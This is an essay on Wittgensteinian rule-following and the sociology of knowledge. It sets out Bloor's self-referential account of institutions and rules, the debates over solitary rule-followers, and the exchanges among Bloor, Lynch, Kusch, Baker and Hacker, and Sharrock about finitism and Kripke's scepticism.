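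A coin is a coin because people call it one. Bloor addresses the apparent circularity of this definition by asking what the customer refers to when she calls the disc a coin. She refers to its status, not its shape or weight, and that status consists in the baker, his suppliers and everyone else calling it a coin too. When the baker calls it a coin, he refers to what she and the others call it. Each person refers to something outside themselves, which is what other people say and do, but the references taken together have no object outside themselves. Bloor calls such a system self-referential and writes that "there is nothing to grasp but the grasping". He says the same of conventions, which each person follows only because others do.

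Money depends on people treating it as money, but that does not make it imaginary. Kabanov (2021), in *Self-reference of knowledge in the strong programme of the sociology of knowledge*, summarises a 1996 paper in which Bloor defends himself against the charge of idealism and brings up Hans Christian Andersen's emperor, whose new clothes existed only in people's talk. The emperor was still naked, whereas a customer can buy bread with something that the baker calls money. Bloor remarks in *Wittgenstein and the Priority of Practice* (2001) that if everyone stopped thinking of coins, the bits of metal would still exist but the coins would vanish.

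The philosopher John Searle similarly holds that a certain kind of paper counts as money because people collectively accept it as money. Hindriks (2005), in *Rules & Institutions*, thinks that Searle's theory also needs an account of what a status allows or requires people to do. For example, money can be used as a means of exchange, and someone with a driving licence may drive. Bloor's account needs this addition too, because a rule would hardly be a rule if it gave nobody grounds to criticise anybody.

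### Anscombe's promises and Barnes's bootstraps

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a pupil and translator of Wittgenstein, asked in "The Question of Linguistic Idealism" (1976) which things depend for their existence on human language. She thought that rules, rights and promises do, unlike horses, which would have existed even if nobody had ever talked about them. She had also noticed that people cannot do some things, such as getting married, without thinking that they are doing them. Yet explaining what a person who is getting married thinks she is doing requires mentioning marriage again. Anscombe wrote "M-ing" for any action of this kind. Bloor says that M-ing has the same circularity he finds in coins, since a ceremony is a wedding partly because the people at it take it to be one.

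Barnes supplied a mechanism in "Social Life as Bootstrapped Induction" (1983). He contrasted terms that people apply to things because of their natural features with terms that they apply because of a social status. You can find out whether something is a leaf by looking at it, but to find out whether somebody belongs to a gang, you look at how the gang treats him. A newcomer who sees the others treat Tom as a member concludes by induction, generalising from what she has seen, that he is one, and she treats him as one herself. Her behaviour is then evidence for the next newcomer, and in simple cases Tom's membership consists only in everybody treating him this way. The induction is "bootstrapped" because the gang's beliefs about Tom sustain the fact they describe.

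Barnes discussed an example from the American sociologist Robert Merton. Suppose that 100 people have each deposited £100 in a bank, which keeps £2,000 in cash and has lent out the other £8,000, so it can repay only 20 depositors at once. If they all expect only a few withdrawals, nobody has a reason to hurry and the bank stays open. If they expect 50 withdrawals, everyone has a reason to be among the first 20 in the queue, and the bank runs out of cash, even though its loans are the same as before. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy and used the idea to explain things he disapproved of, such as bank failures and racial prejudice. Bloor complained that Merton overlooked half of the process, because people's confidence also helps to keep a sound bank sound. Confidence is not enough on its own, since it cannot recover the £8,000 if the borrowers never repay.

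### From six habits to one right answer

Bloor's 2001 essay applies the model to the order "+2". He imagines six people who are told to follow it from 0, each working alone. They will mostly write the same numbers, and when they return they will agree that the numbers are the same. He attributes this to their dispositions, the habits they get from human nature and training. He needs these habits in his account because people could not follow rules at all if everyone constantly had to check what everyone else was doing.

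The habits vary, though. Suppose one of the six is Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1004 after 1000 where the others write 1002, and another is tired and writes 352 after 348. We then have only six lists that agree in most places. Somebody who studied them could report that 1004 is unusual, but that alone would not make it a mistake, any more than being left-handed is a mistake.

Then the six compare their lists and describe what they were doing as adding two. Someone points to the 352, and the tired woman groans and changes it. They tell the pupil that 1004 is wrong, and when he argues they go over the examples again, lose patience, and perhaps stop trusting him to count anything. Bloor calls this talk "glossing". He says a rule exists as an institution only in and through people's references to it, as when they cite it or describe what somebody did as following it, trying to follow it or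 failing to. Without glosses there would be only habits, some more common than others. But glosses alone would not be enough, because six people with no common habits could all say "add two" and write down whatever they liked.

If the rule is like the coin, then when one of the six calls 1002 right, she is referring to the others' treating it as right. As Kabanov reports the 1996 paper, I call something right if, and because, other people call it right. Bloor denies that this kind of consensus is just a statistic about many separate opinions. Five people who each happened to prefer 1002 would be only a majority. They have a shared standard once each of them expects 1002 from the others, relies on getting it, and treats anything else as a lapse.

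Philosophers often use the phrase "collective acceptance" here. A community accepts a step when it treats the step as right in its later use, teaching and corrections. A vote is not enough, so if the six voted for 1004 but went on teaching their children 1002 and sending back bills that skipped 1002, they would not have accepted 1004.

With a standard of this kind, a person can feel right and be wrong. The pupil is as sure of 1004 as the others are of 1002, but his certainty does not affect whether they accept his answer. Any of the others could be in his position tomorrow, so the standard does not belong to any one of them. It provides the distinction Wittgenstein asks for in section 202, between following a rule and thinking that one is following it. Kusch (2002), in *Normativity and Community*, quotes the philosopher Donna Summerfield, who claims that this distinction applies to every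 individual in a community. She does not claim that it applies to the community as a whole, and whether all its members could be wrong together is a separate and harder question.

### Reasonable agreement

Bloor found a scientific case in a 1961 paper by Kuhn on the tables in physics textbooks. These tables, which Kuhn illustrated with a made-up example, list the values a theory predicts beside those experimenters have measured.

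| Theory | Experiment | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.414 | 1.418 | 0.28% |
| 1.732 | 1.725 | 0.40% |
| 2.236 | 2.237 | 0.04% |

None of the pairs match, yet they appear in the textbook as examples of agreement. Kuhn asked how close the numbers have to be, and found no outside criterion that scientists apply consistently, since what they demand varies between fields and periods. He concluded that students learn from the table what the profession counts as "reasonable agreement". The only criterion is that the numbers appear, with the theory, in a text that the profession accepts. Kuhn remarked that he had gone full circle. Bloor thinks this is the same circle as with the coin, because physicists make the agreement reasonable by treating it as reasonable.

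The circle is looser than Kuhn's wording suggests. Physicists can defend a tolerance by pointing to the known errors of their instruments, but they still have to settle among themselves how far beyond the expected error a result may fall before it counts against the theory. They cannot settle the reading itself this way, since no agreement among them will make the instrument show 1.414.

Bloor argues that self-reference matters for words like "pendulum", and not only, as Barnes's contrast might suggest, for terms like "coin" and "member". A child learns "pendulum" as Johnny learned "swan", from a few examples and other people's corrections. Without the corrections, she would apply the word to whatever seemed to her to be a pendulum, and could not be wrong. The weight at the end of the rod swings whether or not anybody talks about it, so the word refers to something independent of us. But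 the rightness of calling this thing a pendulum is a status, which consists in people treating the word as right for it. Bloor concludes that we could not refer to independent things at all without self-referential standards.

That is a much larger claim than the one about money, and the example of the coin supports it only if being right is a status like being a coin. Roth (2003), in *Mistakes*, gives a reason for doubt while criticising Bloor's earlier book on Wittgenstein, from 1983. He argues that an account of meaning must specify in advance what would count as a mistake, and that Bloor's cannot. Anything resembles anything else in some respect, so likeness to past cases rules nothing out, and an appeal to training amounts to saying "this is what we do".

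A finitist has to admit that nothing settles in advance what will be a mistake. The self-referential model instead offers an account of what it is for people to treat a step as a mistake. For familiar steps, this comes close to what Roth wants. Everyone in the room already expected 350 after 348, and would have objected to 352 whenever they saw it. But the tired woman thinks that her 352 was wrong when she wrote it, and would have been wrong if nobody had ever looked. Bloor can explain why she thinks so. He says that a sequence seems to be laid out before us because we follow it so routinely, and that this impression is a product of the practice, not an insight into what causes the practice. Bloor and his critics disagree about whether this explanation also shows the impression to be false.

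### What it takes to count as a rule-follower

The London Underground has a rule for its escalators, "stand right, walk left". Kusch observes that many tourists who cannot read the signs stand on the right anyway. They act in accordance with the rule without following it, because to follow it they would have to know in some way that there is something they are supposed to do. But Wittgenstein says that we follow rules blindly, and it is hard to see how anyone can do something blindly while also thinking that they are doing it.

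Bloor replies that very little thinking is necessary. A bride needs to know that marriage exists and that she is now taking part in it, but she does not need to know the law of marriage. Similarly, somebody thinks she is playing a game if she is acquainted with it, has enough background, forms the right sort of expectations and is responding to a game that is actually going on, even if she cannot state the rules. Each of these things can become routine, so a player can think that she is playing, in this thin sense, without stopping to reflect.

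Bloor says that a rule-follower needs only enough acquaintance with the rule for others to accept her as a participant, and that participants range from experts to people who know only a few of the right words. Being a rule-follower is therefore a status. She has it because of how others treat her, just as a coin is money because people treat it as money, but unlike the coin she must also see herself as taking part.

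The status has consequences. Kusch adopts an analysis of social rules by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, on which the members of a group do more than act alike and criticise those who don't. They also believe that each has a claim on the others to conform, and they feel bound by the rule. A teacher who tells her pupil that he has made a mistake is treating him as somebody on whom she has such a claim. If he keeps writing 1004 and she finally decides that he does not understand "+2" at all, she stops calling his answers mistakes. Nobody accuses a parrot of adding badly. (Nothing in the description so far says that only a human being could hold the status, which is why it matters for trained models.)

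Critics of this view think it confuses having a licence with being able to drive. An examiner licenses people who can already drive, and someone who learned on a deserted farm can drive without a licence. Following a rule, they argue, could likewise be an ability that other people merely recognise. Bloor's best answer is that the two cases differ in what checks the performance. A bad driver on the farm ends up in a ditch, but nothing comparable happens to the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000. His performance is bad only by a standard for "+2", and the ability cannot supply that standard, because we need the standard to say what it is an ability to do.

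### How the circle could begin

If each person who says "coin" refers to the others' use of the word, the first person to say it had nothing to refer to. The same seems true of the first person who corrected somebody's adding. Bloor raises a version of this problem himself in the 2001 essay. Children enter a practice through training, but a trainer must already belong to the practice, and saying that somebody trained her too does not explain how it started. He accepts that he needs a believable story about how practices begin, in which nobody starts with a plan or a theory of the practice. He says that the philosopher John Haugeland may have shown this is possible, and that the final verdict depends on such models.

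We can imagine how a community might come to have a rule for counting. Two shepherds let their sheep through a gate in pairs and make a sound for each pair. They do it alike because they are the same kind of animal and have watched each other. One evening their sounds differ, and one man, worried about his sheep, grabs the other's arm and repeats the movement. Over the years a grunt replaces the grab, and children learn both to count and to grunt at each other. Eventually everyone expects the grunt, heeds it and has a word for what it enforces. By then they are referring to a way of counting that exists because they keep referring to it. This happens gradually, so no single reference to the rule was the first.

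In the paper on the pendulum, Bloor discusses a related circularity. If I call a disc a coin because you do, I must be able to hear you say "coin", and your voice is something outside me. Self-reference therefore depends on our responding to independent things, but he has just argued that reference to independent things depends on self-reference. He answers that neither has to come first. People respond both to their surroundings and to one another from the start, and these responses together produce the patterns that we later describe as reference.

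This answers the worry about time, but there is also a worry about content. If "coin" means only "what others call a coin", we still do not know what they are calling it. With money, we can solve this by describing what people do with coins without using the word. They accept them in exchange for goods. The matching description of "1002 is right" would be that people accept 1002, teach it, and shake their heads at anything else. But a woman who corrects the pupil thinks she is telling him what comes after 1000, not how people respond to different answers. Bloor can reply that she need not know what her practice consists in, just as the bride need not know the law.

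That is a good reply about her, but it does not show that head-shaking and expectation ever amount to an *ought* rather than a well-enforced habit. Gilbert's analysis does arrive at an ought, but only because the people in it already feel bound and say "you ought to". The self-referential model therefore better explains how a standard lasts and spreads than where the idea of a standard came from.

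### Alone on an island

The usual test for a view like Bloor's is a person who has nobody to correct him. Kusch reports that Bloor distinguishes physical from social isolation. A bookkeeper who works alone through the night is physically isolated, but she is not socially isolated, because she expects colleagues to check her figures in the morning. Defoe's Robinson Crusoe is harder to classify. He grew up among other people and then, in Kusch's telling, spent 26 years by himself. One can see him as only physically isolated, like the bookkeeper, or as no longer a member of a community. Individualists therefore prefer a Crusoe who has been alone from birth.

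Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, two leading interpreters of Wittgenstein, imagine Robinson Crusoe decorating his walls with a repeated pattern of a dash and three dots. One day he notices that he has made four dots. Annoyed, he rubs one out and checks the nearby marks against his master pattern. He seems to have made a mistake and corrected it without help.

Meredith Williams replies that Crusoe's behaviour fits other stories equally well. For example, the pattern may have allowed a fourth dot, which he rubbed out in a fit of rebellion. This is weak as an argument about evidence, since an anthropologist could invent similar stories about the corrections in a village. Williams's better point is that Crusoe is correcting a mistake only if the master pattern binds him and is not merely something he feels like copying today. Nobody on the island will hold him to three dots if he prefers four tomorrow.

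Bloor makes a similar demand in his reply to Ruth Millikan, who had tried to base norms on biological function, so that evolutionary history determines what we ought to do. He answered that right and wrong are "actors' categories", ideas that the people who follow a rule apply to themselves and one another. In his view, a norm exists only if the people it governs are aware of it, whereas an evolutionary history can be a fact without anyone knowing it. Describing Crusoe's wall by our own standards shows only that he acts in accordance with a rule, as the tourist on the escalator does.

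Another Crusoe finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and eventually solves it. Norman Lillegard asks where this Crusoe could have got the idea that some arrangement of the colours is a *solution*, rather than just one he happens to like. Kusch compares this Crusoe to ants that follow their own scent trail back to food. The trail is an external guide, but we do not suppose that the ants have any notion of correctness.

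Grant Gillett's example is more troublesome for communitarians. A solitary man stores dried fruit in pots that he has dyed red. Then something changes in his brain and he no longer sees red properly. He thinks his fruit is gone, and later finds that it isn't. Kusch is right that disappointment does not amount to an understanding of correctness, but the man was still wrong about something and found it out by himself. Roth, who does not defend solitary rules, points out that people can make mistakes where there is no rule to break, as when someone on a television dating show tries a hopeless way of impressing his date. The solitary man's mistake is of this kind. He can discover that he was wrong about the fruit, but not that he was wrong about what his own marking system required. Communitarians should therefore claim less than they sometimes do. They can accept that a person alone can be wrong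 about many things, and need to deny only that he can be wrong about what his own rule requires.

Simon Blackburn suggests that a lone rule-follower could treat his past selves as a community and check how he applies a rule today against how he applied it yesterday. Michael Esfeld objects that a past self cannot dispute the present self's judgment, so the present judgment always prevails. A written record would help a little, because it might conflict with how he wants to apply the rule today, but he alone would still decide what it meant.

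Colin McGinn asks us to suppose that everyone else dies while you are asleep, and suggests that you would surely wake up still able to follow rules. Kusch dismisses this as a restatement of individualism, but it shows clearly what is at stake. The coins in your purse would have stopped being money overnight, although nothing in them had changed. If following a rule is a status, as being money is, we should expect you to have lost it in the same way, but if it is an ability, that idea is absurd.

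### The inventor's problem

McGinn also argues that every rule must have had a first follower, its inventor, who followed it alone. Kusch denies that inventing a rule involves following it. Whoever invented the rules of rugby could not have followed them until there were other people to play with. This reply works for rugby but is weaker for a private shorthand or a diet, which seem to need only one person.

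How serious a problem inventors are for the communitarian thesis depends on how strong the thesis is. Kusch distinguishes several versions, which differ on who can follow a rule.

| To follow a rule, a person must | Alone from birth | Adult castaway doing sums | Inventor of a rule that nobody else follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| now belong to a group whose other members follow the same rule | No | Only if he still counts as a member | No |
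| now belong to a group whose members follow some rule or other | No | Only if he still counts as a member | Yes |
| have belonged to such a group at some time | No | Yes | Yes |
| act in ways that some group judges to be like its own following of that rule | Possibly | Yes | No |

Most communitarians hold that past membership is enough. Kripke held the thesis in the last row and thought that we could take even a Crusoe into our community if he passed our tests. Kusch objects that our main test is to ask people to explain themselves, and Crusoe never meets anyone who could ask. Kusch defends the strongest thesis, in the first row, and says that Bloor defends it in his 1997 book.

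His argument for it comes from finitism. Suppose he makes it his rule to go running in the morning. He has not decided in advance what to do about hangovers, visiting relatives or the Olympics on television. Each time one of these comes up, he decides whether to run, and so decides what the rule is. If nobody else has a say, then whatever he decides is right, and he cannot break the rule. His family may correct him over other rules, such as the one about going out to dinner on Sundays, but that does not make it possible for him to break this one.

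This is partly true to life, since people who give up smoking do persuade themselves that cigarettes at parties don't count. But they also smoke alone at home and admit that they have broken their rule. Kusch could answer that they are imagining what their friends would say. Even then, they need only an idea of error that they learned from other people, not friends who share the rule. The reasoning from section 202 supports this weaker thesis better than the one Kusch and Bloor defend.

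The stronger thesis also has an odd result for innovators. It implies that a mathematician who devises a notation and uses it alone for a year is not following a rule during that time, however careful she is. If her colleagues then adopt the notation, they will probably say that she was following a rule from the start. A finitist will treat this claim as part of the classification that people now accept, just as he treated the townspeople's claim that their bird had been a swan all along.

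## The dispute with other readers of Wittgenstein

Some readers of Wittgenstein would agree with the mathematician's colleagues that she followed her rule from the start, and that they discovered this when they learned her notation. Baker and Hacker defended a view of this kind against Kripke in 1984, and several sociologists later used it against Bloor. On this view, the determinist and the finitist both make the mistake of supposing that there is a gap between a rule and its applications that something has to bridge. Its defenders do not claim, as a determinist does, that a mental state or a definition fixes the next step in advance.

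### A rule and the acts that accord with it

A relation between things is internal if they would not be what they are without it. Five is greater than four, for example, and a number that was not greater than four would not be five. Other relations are external, meaning that things could lose them and still be what they are, as a swan on a pond is the same swan after it flies off. Wittgenstein used the idea of an internal relation in his early *Tractatus*, and Baker and Hacker applied it to rules, as Rodin (2020) explains in *The Rule-Following Problem and Wittgenstein's Place in Sociology Studies*. A rule on which 1004 came directly after 1000 would not be the rule "add 2", so nobody can have that rule clearly in mind and still wonder whether it allows 1004 as the next number.

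Kripke's sceptic treats a rule and a person's answers as separate things and asks what connects them. If somebody suggests a mental picture of the series, we would need another rule, for comparing pictures with series, to judge whether the picture fits the original rule and the answers fit the picture. Nobody has such a rule, since people have no technique for applying it and no practice of correcting those who apply it badly. Baker and Hacker conclude that the sceptic's search makes no sense, which is a stronger charge than that it fails. In their view, no third thing connects "add 2" with writing 20006 after 20004, and none is needed.

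Baker and Hacker object to Kripke's appeal to the community on the same grounds. For the community's agreement to connect the rule with 1002, its members must recognise that they agree about *this* rule, which they can do only if they can already tell what accords with it. Their agreement therefore depends on their ability to follow rules and cannot constitute it. Baker and Hacker accept that morality, law and games are full of rules. They deny only that other people's approval is needed to connect a rule with each of its applications.

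Sharrock and Button (1999), in *Do the right thing!*, make a similar complaint about finitism. Finitists ask how a learner can extend a rule beyond the examples she was taught. Sharrock and Button call this problem "malformed" and trace it to misconceptions about how understanding a rule relates to applying it. If a school report said that a girl understood "+2" perfectly but had no idea what comes after 1000, her parents would conclude that she did not understand "+2", rather than that society had yet to decide the answer. Being able to go on is a large part of what we mean by understanding an order like this, so understanding it is not a separate step that comes before working out the next number.

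This is a good argument against anyone who pictures understanding as something stored in the mind that must later produce the steps. It is less effective against quus. Kripke's sceptic can accept every internal relation that Baker and Hacker mention, since addition is internally related to 125 and quus to 5. She asks which of the two functions a person means by "plus", and we cannot answer that from the relation between a function and its values.

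Baker and Hacker would look at what the person does with the word. They say of their solitary Crusoe that his activities must make evident what he counts as following his rules. In practice we do find out what people mean this way. But his activities so far are finite, so the sceptic will ask her question again. Baker and Hacker then decline to answer, because they think she is again asking for a connecting item that nobody needs. The two sides disagree mainly about whether this response is itself an answer.

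### The exchange of 1992

Michael Lynch brought the argument into the study of science. He is an ethnomethodologist, one of the sociologists who follow Harold Garfinkel in studying how people carry out ordinary activities and make sense of them as they go. Ethnomethodologists have also studied laboratory scientists and mathematicians in this way. Lynch (1992), in *Extending Wittgenstein*, argued that Wittgenstein supports this kind of study rather than Bloor's. The chapter appeared in Andrew Pickering's edited collection *Science as Practice and Culture*, with Bloor's reply, "Left and Right Wittgensteinians", and a rejoinder by Lynch.

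In Rodin's account, Lynch makes four charges. One is that Bloor's sociology depends on a sceptical reading of Wittgenstein. Finitely many examples do not fix a rule, and finitely many experimental results do not fully confirm a theory, so Bloor argues that social conventions settle what the examples and results leave open. This allows sociologists to explain the content of arithmetic and physics, but only if Wittgenstein really thought that examples leave a rule unsettled.

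Lynch also argues that Bloor separates rules from the practices in which people use them, and then needs a social mechanism to reconnect the two. In Lynch's view, Bloor would not need this mechanism if he treated rules as part of the work of counting and calculating.

Lynch's most direct charge against sociologists concerns agreement. He says that mathematicians' agreement is visible in the mathematics they do, and that they describe it mathematically. For example, everyone who knows arithmetic agrees that 17 is a prime number. They agree because if 17 had factors other than 1 and itself, one of them would be 4 or less, and none of 2, 3 and 4 divides 17. Adding that these people also belong to an institution tells us nothing more about the number or about why they accept that it is prime. Lynch therefore calls defining the content of mathematics as social a Pyrrhic victory for sociology,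 because sociologists gain the subject but have nothing of their own to say about it.

Finally, Lynch denies that sociologists have a neutral language for describing what scientists do. He argues that sociologists rely on ordinary language and on the habits of their own profession. The philosopher Peter Winch had made a related point in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). Anyone who reports a regularity is saying that people did the same thing again, and so needs a criterion for what counts as the same. If the people are adding, we use arithmetic to judge whether two of them did the same thing.

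Bloor replied that the practice itself produces and maintains the internal relation, so citing that relation explains nothing. The relation between a chess bishop and its diagonal move, for example, is clearly internal, because a piece that moved straight ahead would not be a bishop. But the medieval piece from which the bishop descends jumped exactly two squares, and European players gave it its present move in the late fifteenth century. Players have kept the move since then by teaching it and objecting when somebody gets it wrong. Telling a historian that the pieces would otherwise not be bishops does not explain why they move as they do.

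Lynch could accept all of this history, which explains how people came to have the rule and why they still have it. But the history does not establish the finitist claim that players settle afresh, at each move, what the rule requires. Bloor's reply therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that internal relations leave a sociologist nothing to study, but to support the finitist claim he still needs the argument from finite examples, which his critics reject.

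### A wheel on which two and two make zero

Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2009), in *Two concepts of attachment to rules*, tested the objection on a very simple case, 2 + 2 = 4. They used two distinctions that the philosopher John Rawls drew in 1955 to defend utilitarianism.

Rawls noticed that judges and legislators justify different things. If you ask a judge why a man is going to prison for three years, she will say that a jury convicted him of aggravated assault and that three years is the minimum sentence. If you ask a legislator why anybody goes to prison, he has to explain what punishment is for, and neither answer would work for the other question.

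Rawls also distinguished two conceptions of rules. On the summary conception, people decide many similar cases one by one, then write down a rule to save time. Advice on how to roast a chicken is a rule of this kind, and people can roast a chicken without it. On the practice conception, the rule comes first and makes the action possible. Without the game of baseball, a person could still run across a field and slide into a bag, but that would not be stealing a base. Rawls thought that some rules fit the summary conception, but complained that philosophers had applied it to rules in general.

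Greiffenhagen and Sharrock think Bloor did the same in a 1994 essay. Bloor wanted to show that 2 + 2 = 4 is a convention, and he defined conventions as shared ways of acting that could in principle be otherwise, so he needed an alternative. He imagined a wheel with four positions, marked 0, 1, 2 and 3, on which one adds by turning. Turning two places from 0 leads to 2, and turning two places from 1 leads to 3. But turning two places from 2 leads back to 0, so 2 + 2 = 0. Someone who had always found that 2 + 2 = 4 when adding apples or cows must now decide what to make of this, and Bloor says that nothing in her earlier sums contains the correct response.

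He expected an opponent to say that mathematicians can prove that 2 + 2 = 4. Following the philosopher J. L. Mackie, he answered that the formal proofs presuppose the ordinary procedures of arithmetic that they are supposed to justify. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock agree, but they doubt that anybody needed the justification in the first place.

They say that the wheel is another practice that uses the same signs, arithmetic modulo 4. Its numerals mark positions, like the numbers on houses, and nobody thinks that number 12 and number 14 make 26 houses. One can also count the wheel's positions in the ordinary way and get four. The answer 0 is as compulsory in the wheel's arithmetic as 4 is in ours. Wittgenstein had said in a lecture that we must distinguish a necessity in the system from a necessity of the whole system. Bloor's wheel shows that nobody is compelled to use ordinary arithmetic, but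 it doesn't justify answering 0 to somebody who *is* using it. If you pay for something that costs £1.84 with a ten-pound note, you should still get £8.16 back.

I think this defeats the wheel as an example — it shows less than Bloor wanted.

Their claim that finitism is the summary conception under another name is only partly fair. The story about apples and cows gives some grounds for it, because it makes 2 + 2 = 4 sound like a generalisation from many counts. But on the summary conception, people can describe their cases before they have the rule. The five theses contradict this, because they leave open whether a new case counts as "adding" at all.

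The pupil who writes 1004 is also a harder case for Greiffenhagen and Sharrock than the wheel. He thinks he is adding two, so he is not proposing another arithmetic. They would say that he is not adding two, whatever he intends, just as somebody who recites 2, 4, 6, 8, 13 is not counting by twos. A finitist agrees, but wants to know what the practice's requirement consists in at a step that nobody has yet taken. The practice conception takes that requirement for granted.

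Their further claim that mathematics has no role like the legislator's is doubtful. The mathematicians who argued about the hollow cube were deciding what "polyhedron" should cover, and did so as part of their mathematics. The distinction between working within a practice and changing it is clear for small sums, where hardly anyone finds finitism plausible, but much less clear for concepts still in dispute, where Bloor's evidence is better.

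The title of their article refers to a further disagreement, about why people insist that 2 + 2 *must* be 4. Bloor once compared our attitude to calculation with the ideology that surrounds a monarchy. He thinks people take their arithmetic to be in the nature of things, and that sociology can loosen this attachment. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock expect somebody who saw the wheel to be mildly amused and go on calculating as before. She already uses a twelve-hour clock, on which 12 acts as 0. She says 2 + 2 must be 4 because she assumes the question is about the everyday arithmetic that everyone learns from times tables.

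That is the more believable picture of people who calculate, though neither side offers a survey of what those people believe. It also includes a little sociology, since schooling and daily use explain why one arithmetic is the default. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock do not dispute this. They object to the form of Bloor's explanation, in which the compulsion people feel within arithmetic is a mistake about arithmetic as a whole.

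### When a community may say that someone means addition

Kripke agreed with his sceptic that no fact makes it true that Jones means addition by "plus". A straight solution would find such a fact. Kripke instead offered a sceptical solution, which admits that there is no such fact and shows that we can manage without it. He began by replacing the question of what makes the statement about Jones true with two others: when people may make it, and how making it is useful to them.

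If we consider Jones on his own, he may say that he means addition whenever he feels confident of it, and he may give whatever answer he feels inclined to give. Nobody has grounds to tell him he is wrong. If he has a teacher, she says that he has learned to add once he gets enough small sums right and his mistakes with larger sums are of a familiar kind, such as forgetting to carry. "Right" here means that he gives the answers she would give. From then on, other people treat him as someone who can add. If he began to answer 5 to sums like 68 + 57, and nobody could explain it as a slip, they would stop treating him that way.

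We are inclined to think that if Jones means addition, he will *therefore* say 125. Kripke instead says that if Jones does not say 125, the others will stop saying that he means addition. The two conditionals are logically equivalent, but the second does not lead us to look inside Jones for a state that produces the answer.

Kripke uses the example of a grocer to explain why we attribute meanings to each other. A customer who asks for five apples relies on the grocer to count as she does, and she deals with him because she takes him to mean the same thing by "five". This works only because people with the usual training mostly give the same answers. Kripke treats this agreement as a brute fact. He does not explain it by saying that they have all grasped the same rule, because his sceptic has just argued that there is no fact about which rule a person has grasped.

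Kripke denied that the right answer to a sum is, by definition, whatever nearly everybody would say. Bloor, by contrast, treats being right as a status, like being money. Kripke describes the conditions under which people call an answer right, but he offers no theory of what makes it right.

Kripke was willing to count even Crusoe as a rule-follower if he passed our tests. Baker and Hacker objected that Crusoe might have invented rules quite unlike ours, in which case it would not matter how most English speakers would respond. Leslie Stevenson, whom Kusch quotes in *Normativity and Community*, doubts that there is an answer to whether Crusoe follows rules. He argues that nobody has ever met an articulate person who grew up alone, so there is no reason to expect our concept of following a rule to contain guidance for the case. This is a finitist view of the concept of a rule itself. Kusch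 sympathises with it, though he still hopes to show that the individualist's interpretations of such cases are implausible.

### Why Kusch wanted the sceptic back

Kusch returned to the quarrel between Bloor and Lynch in "Rule-Scepticism and the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge" (2004). He sided with SSK but thought Bloor had been wrong to reject Kripke's rule-scepticism. Bloor's model of institutions suggests a straight solution, although he called Kripke's book brilliant and Rodin presents him as the sociologist who developed Kripke's solution most consistently. On this model, there is a fact about what somebody means, just as there is a fact that a disc is a coin, and philosophers missed it because they looked inside one person's head.

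Kusch objects that finitism does not answer the sceptic on its own. It explains how people go on applying a word by appealing to the likenesses they see and to their dispositions, and the sceptic can question both. Johnny calls a bird a swan because it is like the swans he knows. Let us say that two birds are "quike" if they are alike and he meets them before he is ten, or unlike and he meets them later. If Johnny is nine, all his judgements so far fit quikeness as well as likeness. The sceptic can then ask what makes it the case that he has been going by likeness and not quikeness.

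Appealing to dispositions does not settle what someone means either. When the tired woman wrote 352 after 348, she was disposed to write it. We can say that she was really disposed to add two and that tiredness interfered only if we have already decided that she meant adding two.

The same doubt applies to a group, whose expectations and corrections are also finite. If Bloor says that nothing in them fixes the later steps, and that the members will settle those steps when they reach them, he has accepted the sceptic's conclusion. If he says that the institution already fixes those steps, he has become a communitarian determinist. He cannot want the second, because he wrote that "we create meaning as we move from case to case". This is a strong reason for SSK to accept the scepticism openly and adopt a solution like Kripke's, which does not need a fact that fixes the later steps.

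It also changes how a defender of SSK can answer Lynch. Kusch responds to the charge that the programme depends on scepticism by saying that it should. He had already set aside the question of whether this misreads Wittgenstein in *Normativity and Community*. He believes Wittgenstein was on the communitarian side, but he argues for the community thesis on its merits, so a mistake about Wittgenstein would not refute it.

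In the same book, Kusch answers the charge that sociologists separate rules from practices. He holds that people give a rule its content by applying it. A baseball player who had to think of the rules while chasing the ball would play badly, and he mostly follows the precedent of what players have always done. His conduct still differs from instinct, because players can also state, cite and argue about the rules. On this account, the rule never existed apart from the practice, so nobody has to join the two.

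Kusch can agree with Lynch that agreement in mathematics is visible in the mathematics itself. Like Bloor, he treats right and wrong as ideas that the rule-followers themselves use, so a sociologist of mathematics has to learn some mathematics. Once she understands the arguments about polyhedra, she can still ask why Jonquières excluded the picture frame when others kept it and restricted the theorem. Lynch's charge that she has nothing to add is more damaging when everyone agrees, as they do about 17.

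Kusch does not claim to use a neutral language either. He starts from how *we* decide whether somebody is following a rule, and he does not expect "rules are social" to be true by definition. Bloor's reflexivity tenet commits him to something similar. Winch's point about sameness still stands, but it requires only that sociologists say whose criterion they are using when they report that people went on in the same way.

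The drawback of these answers is that scepticism applies equally to every step anyone has taken, so it cannot explain why people took one step and not another. The fact that no rule compelled the mathematicians does not help a sociologist explain why they split as they did, because no rule compelled them when they all agreed about the cube either.

### What remains in dispute

Bloor and Sharrock replied to Kusch in the same year. Bloor's theory of institutions gives him a way to resist the sceptic's argument. The sceptic asks for a fact that already contains every future answer, but finitists have never claimed that such a fact exists. It is a fact that a coin is money today, even though nothing about it settles what bakers will accept in a hundred years. In the same sense, it can be a fact that six people mean addition, because of how they now treat one another's answers.

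Kusch could say that this concedes everything the sceptic wanted and merely keeps the word "fact". He and Bloor disagree partly about that word and partly about causes. Bloor wants habits and institutions to explain what people do, so he has to be able to say what the habits are habits *of*. On Kripke's account, we decide this by the same tests we use for anybody, without supposing that a further fact lies behind the description.

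Sharrock (2004) rejected the debate in *No Case to Answer*. His articles with Button and Greiffenhagen show why someone with his views would reject it. If the problem about extending a rule is malformed, it needs no solution, straight or sceptical, and it does not matter whether Bloor or Kusch has the better answer.

| | Is there a gap between the rule and the next step? | What could close it? | Does the step need an explanation? |
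|---|---|---|---|
| **Baker and Hacker, Lynch, Sharrock** | No. A rule without that step would be a different rule. | Nothing, because there is nothing to close. | No. "That is what adding two is" is a complete answer. |
| **Bloor** | Yes. Past uses and definitions leave the step open. | An institution, made up of shared habits, expectations and corrections. | Yes, by causes that include social ones. |
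| **Kusch, following Kripke** | Yes, and it affects likenesses and dispositions too. | No fact. People have conditions for saying what someone means, and they rely on one another's agreement. | Not by a fact about meaning. Sociologists can still explain why particular people judged as they did. |

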